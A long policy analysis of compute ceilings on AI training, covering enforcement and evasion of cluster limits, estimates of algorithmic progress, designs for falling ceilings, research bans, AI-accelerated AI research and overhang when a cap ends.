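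MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is equivalent to two standard servers, less than 1/600 of the size at which satellites can reliably detect a cluster, so nobody could enforce it by looking for buildings. Scher and colleagues propose combining mandatory reporting and supply-chain records with intelligence work, surprise inspections and protection for whistleblowers. These methods can find a small cluster if someone sold the chips, serviced them or worked on the project. But smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer records, so a tip-off is less likely.

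Inspectors might miss larger clusters if they are deliberately concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. At 40% utilisation, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would exceed MIRI's ceiling in three days but would take eight years to exceed a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 would exceed the higher ceiling in less than ten months.

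A ceiling of 10^24 therefore depends almost entirely on the search for existing chips when the agreement begins. Once the register covers new chips, the hidden stock can't grow and will gradually wear out. Smuggling before that point makes the search harder, and the chips smuggled into China through 2025 alone would be enough for dozens of clusters of 10,000 chips. Starting the register years before any ceiling takes effect would reduce the problem without committing a government to a cap.

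### Training spread over many sites

A limit on each site is less effective if a developer can train one model across several sites. In ordinary training, many groups of chips work on different examples and combine their adjustments to the parameters after every step. This requires very fast connections, so developers put the chips in one place. Newer low-communication methods let each group take many steps before it exchanges results with the others.

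Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion parameters at several sites with 16 H100s each. At 40% utilisation, one site takes 47 seconds to complete a training step of a million tokens. A full set of adjustments in 16-bit form is 100 gigabytes, which takes 800 seconds to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the sites exchanged results after every step, their chips would be idle for about 94% of the time. If they exchanged results every 500 steps, the chips would work for six and a half hours between exchanges and be idle for about 3% of the time.

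However, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model usually learns less from the same amount of computation, and this inefficiency tends to grow with the number of sites. Slow or unreliable sites can hold up the rest. Each site also normally has to store a complete copy of the model and the working data for training it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 80 billion parameters at the usual 16 bytes each. Developers can split a larger model between sites, but then the sites have to communicate much more often.

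Even a large loss of efficiency would leave this method much faster than training at one small site. A developer with 16 H100s at each of 100 sites would have 1,600 chips. At 40% utilisation, the chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if they worked as well as a single cluster. If spreading them out halved their speed, the run would take 36 days, compared with five years at one site. The run would still be illegal under MIRI's agreement, but each site would be within the cluster limit and would look like a small business with two servers. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $50 million.

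Low-communication training also weakens technical restrictions on linking chips. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would restrict bandwidth or latency so that chips can't exchange data quickly enough to train together. Because this training needs far less bandwidth, the restrictions would have to be much tighter and might then interfere with permitted work. The software in the March draft would have had the same problem if it blocked only fast connections. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that low-bandwidth training could eventually move onto consumer graphics chips, which most proposals would not track.

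The November rule's provision on linked data centres partly closes this gap by adding up capacity across a network. It works best when one operator runs all the sites and knows that they share work. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres and connect them with its own software. Each operator would see a customer below the threshold. It's unclear whether the sites would count as linked, and the chip sellers would have little chance of discovering the connection. At 40% utilisation, the 7,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks, or twelve weeks if the distance between sites halved their speed.

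A regulator could catch this by adding up each customer's use across providers, but the providers would have to share their records with a common authority. For chips that a developer owns, a register is better protection than a limit on each site, because 1,600 H100s appear in the sales records wherever their owner puts them.

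## Whether the ceiling should fall over time

Because training methods keep improving, a fixed ceiling allows a more capable model each year. If legislators set the ceiling to prevent developers from building a model with a dangerous capability, better methods may eventually let developers build one without exceeding it.

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of k each year. To hold the capability of the best legal model constant, the ceiling has to fall equally fast:

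C(t) = C(0) / k^t

C(0) is the initial ceiling, and C(t) is the ceiling after t years. At k = 3, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP must fall to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. If legislators leave it at 10^25, a developer can by then legally train a model that would have required 9 × 10^25 FLOP when the law took effect.

The cluster limit has to fall too. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that better methods weaken a cap by making it possible to train dangerous models both within the legal limit for monitored clusters and on clusters too small to monitor. MIRI's draft agreement, which Barnett co-wrote, allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At k = 3, that limit would have to fall to a single H100 after two and a half years.

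### Estimates of k

An early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 a year.

For language models, the usual figure of about three comes from the 2024 study by Ho and co-authors that MIRI cites. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which gives k = 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of two to six. The 2024 study leaves out post-training, and its data end before developers began releasing reasoning models.

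*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used newer models and a wider set of tests. It put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale, then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone. The models in each family differ in compute but share the same methods and data. The paper attributed any further gains at the frontier to better methods and data, which gave a central estimate of k = 6.

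Their range for k is wide, from 1 to 50, mostly because the three model families give different values. The first two give 4 or 5, while Llama 3.1 gives about 20. The researchers could not explain the difference and trust the Llama 3.1 figure less. They separately estimated k for the models with the most efficient methods at each date, whether or not these were the most capable, and got about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

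MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the main estimates. It takes a series of capability levels from an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, finds the smallest amount of compute that any model had used to reach each level, and measures how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across the levels was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was close to 60. Individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000. The author forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

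Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for its result. Rerunning the analysis without them lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16, and Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong. He still preferred the median, and he still thought the estimate was too high because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks and reasoning models move some of the cost from training to inference. But he agreed that three was too low for this kind of progress.

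Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a newer estimate that includes post-training. The best guess for k is about 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The post also reports that published estimates for pre-training range from 1.1 to 300, and that the data behind them are poor.

### Why the estimates differ

MIRI's figure measures catch-up, which is how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best model anyone can train with a given amount of compute. Catch-up is often faster, because a developer can train on an existing stronger model's outputs and already knows the goal is achievable. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a distilled version of the language model BERT that kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute.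 Ho, Denain and their co-authors left distilled models out of their calculation, which is one reason their figure is lower.

The definition makes a large difference in the data of Mertens and colleagues. Methods shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient over the study period, or about 2.3 times as efficient each year. The least compute used to reach a low score fell faster. If that fall took the whole 29 months, k was about 5 among major developers and about 40 with small developers included.

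A ceiling below the frontier probably has to allow for both kinds of progress in turn. At first, legal developers would be catching up with models from before the cap and could use those models as teachers, so the higher estimates of k would apply. Once legal models matched the strongest existing ones, developers would have no better teacher, and the lower estimates for frontier progress would be more relevant.

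The counting rule also changes k. Distillation saves much less counted compute under Aguirre's rule, which includes the teacher's training. A law that used this rule could lower its ceiling more slowly than one that counted only the student's training.

The value of k may also depend on the size of the run. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If most improvements help large runs more than small ones, a k measured near the frontier is too high for a ceiling that has already fallen a long way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop helping unless compute grows as well, so a cap might itself slow progress.

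Much of the gain in efficiency may come from data rather than algorithms. Epoch AI notes that if efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. The two designs don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large. Better-filtered text and synthetic data probably account for much of it, although Epoch AI isn't sure that even they would explain the full amount.

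### A schedule from 10^25 FLOP

The table applies the formula to a ceiling that starts at 10^25 FLOP, using the main estimates of k.

| Time since start | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 10 | k = 16 | k = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 |
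| 5 years | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 10^20 | 9.5 × 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^16 |
| **Reaches 10^22 after** | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

If the ceiling fell below about 10^22 FLOP, MIRI's monitoring threshold, the ban would begin to cover ordinary computing. One H100 at 40% utilisation takes nine and a half months to perform that much computation. At k = 16, the ceiling would fall so far in five years that the same chip would reach it in under seven hours.

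A higher starting ceiling delays this. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP falls to 10^22 after 10.5 years at k = 3, or just over 4 years at k = 16. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 would fall to that level in 4.2 and 1.7 years, respectively. But the higher ceiling also allows much more capable models from the start.

An error in k compounds every year. If legislators assume k = 3 and the true value is 10, the ceiling is 37 times too high after three years. If they assume 16 and the true value is 3, it is about 150 times too low, and new legal models get worse each year. Across Epoch AI's 80% range for k, the ceiling after three years could be anywhere from 8 × 10^19 to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. Evidence this uncertain is hardly enough to fix a rate in law for many years in advance.

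### Four designs

A fixed ceiling is the simplest design and lets companies plan years ahead, but it keeps capability constant only if methods stop improving. Few of the proposals rely on it. Miotti and Wasil, Aguirre, Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Scher and colleagues all expect someone to revise the number. MIRI's agreement comes closest to a fixed ceiling in practice, because its ban on research is meant to make frequent cuts unnecessary.

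In a scheduled fall, the law contains a formula or a list of yearly limits. Legislators don't have to vote on each cut, and developers know in advance what they may train. Yudkowsky called for a ceiling that falls over the years but gave no rate. The weakness is that legislators have to choose the rate before they know how fast methods will improve.

An agency or treaty body can revise the ceiling every year to reflect new evidence. Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty would require member states to review its thresholds at least once a year, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also provides for a yearly adjustment. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel that meets regularly and regulators who can act quickly on its advice, as the European Commission can with the EU's reporting threshold.

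The panel would use a broad set of capability tests to decide when to lower the ceiling. It could do so when a new model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. For example, if a developer matched last year's reference model with a fifth of the compute, the panel could cut the ceiling to a fifth of its previous level. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

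This method would give developers a reason to hide their progress, since announcing a more efficient model would lower the ceiling for every company, including their own. Mertens and colleagues found that company-specific technology could change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61, so a panel that saw only published models might set the ceiling far too high for the most efficient developer.

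Scher and colleagues give the job to a technical body that answers to an executive council, initially the United States and China. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the ceiling, the cluster limit or the boundaries of banned research. The change would expire after thirty days unless the council approved it. Either country could veto approval, so if they disagreed about an emergency cut, the ceiling would go back up. A treaty could reverse this default by combining revision with a scheduled fall, so that the ceiling kept falling unless both countries agreed to stop it.

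The last design lets the ceiling rise once developers or researchers have shown that larger models are safe. Gladstone's plan uses this design, and Aguirre's ceiling could move up or down. PauseAI and MIRI would instead keep their restrictions until developers or researchers met the two groups' safety conditions.

A law can combine this with a fall, because the ceiling falls to offset better training methods and rises when people learn to control more capable models. Suppose that after two years at k = 3, researchers show that models with ten times the effective compute are safe. The ceiling should then be divided by nine to offset the better methods and multiplied by ten to reflect the safety result, so the number in the law should rise by about 11%.

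### Reporting thresholds and the opposite pressure

Critics of reporting thresholds usually want them to rise, so that regulators don't spend time on the growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. If a threshold rose fivefold a year, in line with the compute of the largest models, it would go from 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP in three years. A ceiling that started at the same level and fell by a factor of k = 3 each year would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP by then, less than a three-thousandth of the threshold.

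A reporting threshold selects the leading models of its time for closer attention, so it makes sense to raise it as the frontier advances. A ceiling keeps models below a fixed level of capability, however much compute companies can afford, so it makes sense to lower it as better methods reach that level with less compute. Legislators who turned a reporting threshold into a ban would therefore also need to change the rule for revising it. Otherwise, companies could use the familiar argument that more and more models are reaching the threshold to get the ceiling raised, even though better methods would be a reason to lower it.

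### Objections to a falling ceiling

A ceiling that keeps falling will eventually reach computers that people own at home. Barnett accepts that compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues say it's unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

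Cheaper hardware brings that point closer. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the amount of computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. At k = 3, the cost of reaching a given capability therefore falls by a factor of 3.9 a year. After five years at that rate, someone could match a million-dollar run at MIRI's ceiling for about $1,100.

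The fall is also unlikely to stop soon for lack of further improvements. Forethought estimates, very roughly, that better software could increase effective compute by about twelve orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Lowering a ceiling from 10^25 to 10^22 is a fall of only three orders of magnitude.

Supporters of a falling ceiling can reply that it still gains time. At k = 3, the ceiling would take more than six years to fall from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP. That could be enough for a pause of a few years, during which researchers work on safety and governments build better monitoring. The reply is weak if the halt is meant to last decades or if k is closer to 16.

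Regulators may also lower the ceiling too late. At k = 16, a six-month delay lets the effective compute of the largest legal run grow fourfold. A regulator that revises the ceiling once a year can allow for this growth by setting the ceiling at the level needed at the end of the year. The ceiling would then be k times lower than necessary at the start of the year, which is a severe restriction at k = 16.

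Sudden advances are harder to allow for. The 2024 study by Ho and co-authors estimated that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of average progress. A regulator might get little warning of another such advance. In tests on simulated data, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the speed of AI progress within two or three months, but their method also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration. The method is therefore reliable enough to prompt an investigation, but not to lower the ceiling automatically.

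Political pressure could delay revisions further. A company that has bought chips for a planned run will resist a cut that makes the run illegal, and a government may not want to weaken its own leading company. A published schedule makes delay less likely because companies know about each cut before they buy the chips, but a legislature could still amend the schedule.

### Banning research instead

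If nobody discovered better training methods, k would be 1 and the ceiling could stay where it was. MIRI's agreement is meant to come close to this by banning research that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose models or reduce the compute needed to train them. Barnett thinks any government that wants to restrain AI for more than a few months probably needs some restrictions on research.

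The ban in Scher and colleagues' draft also covers distributed training methods that would help developers evade monitoring, the design of more efficient AI chips, and advances in manufacturing them. An international division would sort restricted research into work allowed under supervision and work that is forbidden. Member states could not fund, publish or teach forbidden research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

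To check compliance, inspectors from the United States and China could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The authorities could also track where former AI researchers work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred of them may be critical to progress at the frontier. That is few enough people to monitor. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics, so a small group could work unnoticed on a method that didn't need many chips.

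If data quality accounts for much of the progress, the authority would have to restrict work on training data as well as on algorithms. The draft covers methods for selecting and generating data. This makes the ban more complete but harder to define, because cleaning a dataset for a medical model can produce techniques that improve a general one.

Barnett describes other ways a ban could fail. Researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and states may refuse to let foreign inspectors into classified programmes, even if those programmes do no forbidden work. If AI systems learn to do AI research on their own, restrictions on human researchers will be far less effective.

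There is some precedent for restricting research. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen produces it. The draft acknowledges that nobody has settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the principle of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be harder to restrict than nuclear secrets, because much of the knowledge is already public and companies worldwide use it in ordinary products.

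A ban on research is much more intrusive than a falling ceiling, at least at first, because it restricts what people may study, publish and teach rather than what they may do with large clusters. The difference narrows as the ceiling falls, because enforcing a very low ceiling would mean inspecting personal computers.

A research ban would make the ceiling last longer even if it only slowed research. If the ban reduced k from 3 to 1.5, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would take 17 years to fall to 10^22, instead of about six. For a pause of two or three years, a falling ceiling could be mostly sufficient without restrictions on research, unless k turned out to be near the top of the estimates. For a halt of several decades, governments would need to slow research a great deal or accept that the ceiling would eventually stop working.

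## How much AI could still improve under a ceiling

A ceiling on training compute limits one source of progress but still allows others, such as more efficient methods. Suppose that without a ceiling, the compute used in the largest runs would grow fivefold a year while methods became three times as efficient. Effective compute, the product of the two, would then grow 15-fold a year without a ceiling and threefold with a fixed one. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so the ceiling would slow progress to about 40% of the pace without one. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, progress would be nearly 60% as fast as without a ceiling.

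This assumes that methods would improve as quickly under a ceiling as they do now. They might improve more slowly, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. But a ceiling would also free chips, which developers could use to give existing models more time on each problem or to run AI systems that do AI research.

### The compute that new methods need

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. He chose these models because they were among the best open models when they came out and their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, he added up the compute of all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and estimated the speed of the hardware they ran on.

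The table shows five of his examples, with the hardware converted to H100-equivalents.

| Innovation | What it does | Experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Basic design of current language models | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
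| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step of the transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Divides a model's working data among many chips | negligible | 50 |

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under a cap. A hardware limit of 8 H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a limit on total operations equal to GPT-2's training compute. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

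The proposed ceilings would have blocked even less. The experiments behind the transformer used 1/25,000 of MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and 1/250 of its monitoring threshold. A ceiling also applies to each run separately, whereas Barnett added up all the runs in a paper. Cluster limits could have had more effect. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training because they carry out the same arithmetic more efficiently, but their inventors still had to test them on suitable hardware. ZeRO's inventors used about three times as much computing capacity as MIRI would allow outside monitored facilities.

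Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything companies kept secret, so innovation took more compute than they show. They also cover only pre-training. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. A cap might even steer them towards methods that suit small training runs, which are the methods that would weaken it most.

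The compute used to develop new methods is also growing. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, compute use rose about 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. A strict cap might then slow research, which it would not have done before.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

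Barnett gave every innovation the same weight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured the contributions of different innovations and found that two of them accounted for most of the gain.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" examines the sources of the gain estimated by Ho and co-authors, who found that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its experiments trained small models with one modern component removed at a time and measured how much more compute each needed to reach the same performance. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Their separate effects, including that of the switch to the transformer, multiply to a 21.7-fold gain, but the components overlapped, and using them all together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

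Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at a range of sizes and estimated that the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM would reach a factor of 352 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. Another gain came from dividing compute differently between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and co-authors had recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. The 2022 paper on the Chinchilla model found that developers should increase both equally, which improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The other innovations add a factor of 2.6.

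If most gains depend on scale, the historical rate of algorithmic progress partly reflects growth in compute. A transformer looks better every year as developers use it for larger runs, even if nobody improves the design. A fixed ceiling would end that source of progress. The gains that don't depend on scale, a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, come to about 9% a year. The reconstruction falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. Even if that whole gap were independent of scale, the rate would be about 30% a year, far below the usual estimate of threefold a year.

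These rates are probably too low for the next few years. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, and their study ends before the recent advances in reinforcement learning. Distillation from existing models would also help developers under a ceiling. The study's largest models had only 29 million parameters, so its result for 2023 extrapolates a trend across several orders of magnitude. A small error in the slope would change that result considerably.

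A new design as important as the transformer would also interrupt any steady rate of improvement. Barnett's figures show that the transformer took little compute to invent, and a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is high enough to allow nearly all the gains that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to it. But researchers might overlook a successor that performed no better than existing designs in small tests. Such tests can mislead, and later researchers traced the mistake in Kaplan's recommendation partly to the small size of his models.

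### Whether researchers can replace compute

If talented researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, restricting chips will do little to slow research. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity above one means that more researchers can largely make up for less compute. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis.

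*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used more of it per employee. The size of this shift gave an estimate of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

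However, researchers may need experiments close to the size of the leading models, and those became more expensive as the models grew. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a different measure of what compute provides:

near-frontier experiments ∝ research compute ÷ training compute of frontier models

With this measure, the elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of about zero implies that adding researchers would help very little without more experiments.

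The data can't settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

The formula implies that if the law stops training runs from growing but lets companies buy more chips, they can run more full-sized experiments. At 40% utilisation, a company with 10,000 H100s could complete about 126 runs of 10^24 FLOP a year. Researchers could then test ideas at the largest legal size, instead of testing them on small models and hoping that the results would hold. A ceiling on its own could therefore speed up research into efficient training, even if compute and researchers are poor substitutes.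 MIRI's agreement would limit this through its monitoring of smaller runs and its ban on research.

### More compute for each answer

A developer can also use more compute to run a finished model, most simply by letting it reason for longer. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so a 50,000-token answer takes 3.7 × 10^15 FLOP, or nine seconds on one H100 at 40% utilisation. A developer could generate 270 million such answers with the compute of one training run at MIRI's ceiling.

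Ho and Berg estimated in 2025, in work cited by Gundlach and colleagues, that the move from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. By that estimate, a reasoning model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match a conventional model trained with 10^25. But reasoning models cost much more to run, and they need further training to reason well. That training would count towards most ceilings.

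Developers have already made this switch, so it won't provide another tenfold gain for models that reason today. The switch matters more if legislators base a ceiling on the performance of older models. If they capped training at GPT-4's compute because it was the most capable model they could accept, they would have accounted for its knowledge but not for what a similar model could do with an hour of reasoning.

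Running a model many times can help with tasks where a program can check the answer. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

This works well for software with good tests and for mathematics that a computer can verify. It works less well for deciding which research project is worth pursuing, because someone still has to pick the best of the 50 answers. Real attempts also tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller than the formula predicts. As Ord pointed out, a model may be unable to use much of the extra compute.

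Several copies of a model can also divide up a larger project and use tools such as search engines and programming environments. Cluster limits restrict how many copies can run at one site, but they still allow many. If each copy of DeepSeek-V3 generates 50 tokens a second and the chips reach 10% utilisation, sixteen H100s, MIRI's limit outside monitored facilities, could run about 430 copies. A facility of 10,000 H100s, the largest that *A Narrow Path* would permit, could run about 270,000. The assumed utilisation is low because inference usually makes poorer use of chips than training does.

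If one copy of a model can't plan a research project, hundreds of thousands working together may not be able to either. But a ceiling doesn't limit the compute used to run copies, and developers could use the copies' best answers to train the next model under the ceiling. The rules for synthetic data determine how much of the compute used to generate those answers counts towards that model's total.

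### AI systems that do AI research

The strongest evidence on whether AI already speeds up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi's commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and about 15 staff interviews.

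METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

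METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This suggests that a training ceiling might not stop progress, because developers could keep using their existing models as research assistants. But METR ruled out only faster growth as the cause, so its finding doesn't show how quickly Anthropic would progress if training compute stopped growing.

In its assessment, METR also considered what might hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. However, its view changed several times as it received more information, and it said it was not confident in the result. It was also studying a company free to use its chips as it liked. A legal cap could cause a severe compute shortage at a company that would have none under its own plans.

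Outsiders can't check this part of the assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

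The benchmark index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on the rest of a researcher's work. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it is. But the index could understate the acceleration if further automation is already adding to it.

Individual productivity is a poor guide to a company's overall progress, because engineers who write code faster still have to wait for experiments to finish. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves in informal polls as about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Earlier in 2026, the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that a 1.6-fold increase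 in engineering speed would accelerate overall AI progress only about 1.15-fold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments as well. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

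Labour includes work by both people and AI. If labour and research compute both double, the speed of progress doubles too, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37. If research compute stayed the same, AI would have to multiply labour by 3.5 to double the speed. Once Tadepalli allows for growth in research compute, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

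He concludes that regulators should restrict the compute companies use for research. Under this formula, AI would still speed up research if research compute were frozen, but much less. A tenfold increase in labour would speed up progress by a factor of 3.5 instead of ten. The exponents are assumptions, and Whitfill and Wu's results show how little evidence there is for choosing them. But a limit on total research compute would restrict experiments that a limit on the largest training run would not.

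thezvi draws a much more alarming conclusion from METR's findings, that a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. METR's own uncertainty is too wide to support a date that precise. It reported that AI was mainly assisting researchers, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. METR's follow-up on public models, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure.

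The immediate danger to a ceiling is that AI researchers shorten its useful life. If methods normally become three times as efficient each year, making two years' progress in one would make them nine times as efficient. At that rate, a ceiling would have to fall from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP in just over three years, instead of more than six, to hold capability constant.

### Overhang when a cap ends

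Chips and methods that developers can't fully use under a cap create an overhang. If the cap is lifted or broken, developers can use them all at once. Critics argue that a temporary cap could therefore replace several years of gradual progress with one large jump, leaving people little time to notice new dangers and respond.

Suppose that the computing power available for a large run grows 2.5-fold a year during a three-year cap, and that methods become three times as efficient each year. At the end of the cap, the effective compute of the largest possible run has grown by:

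(2.5 × 3)^3 ≈ 420

About 16 of that comes from hardware and 27 from better methods. The size of the jump depends on how much of the improvement developers could already use under the cap. The next table assumes that the ceiling starts at the compute of the largest existing run and that all runs take the same length of time. Effective compute starts at 1.

| Rules during the three years | Best legal run before lifting | Largest run just after lifting | Jump |
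|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling, clusters grow | 27 | 420 | 16-fold |
| Ceiling falls threefold a year, clusters grow | 1 | 420 | 420-fold |
| Fixed ceiling, clusters stay the same size | 27 | 27 | none |
| Ceiling falls threefold a year, clusters stay the same size | 1 | 27 | 27-fold |

A falling ceiling holds capability constant better than a fixed one, but it leaves a larger overhang. Under a fixed ceiling, developers use better methods as they arrive, so only the extra hardware contributes to the jump when the cap ends. None of these training runs would exceed what developers could have reached after three years without a cap. The objection is to how quickly capability would rise, and it applies only if the cap ends before people have learned to control the more capable models.

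The total could be much larger if AI speeds up research. If methods improved twice as fast, they would contribute a factor of 729 over three years instead of 27, and the total would be about 11,000.

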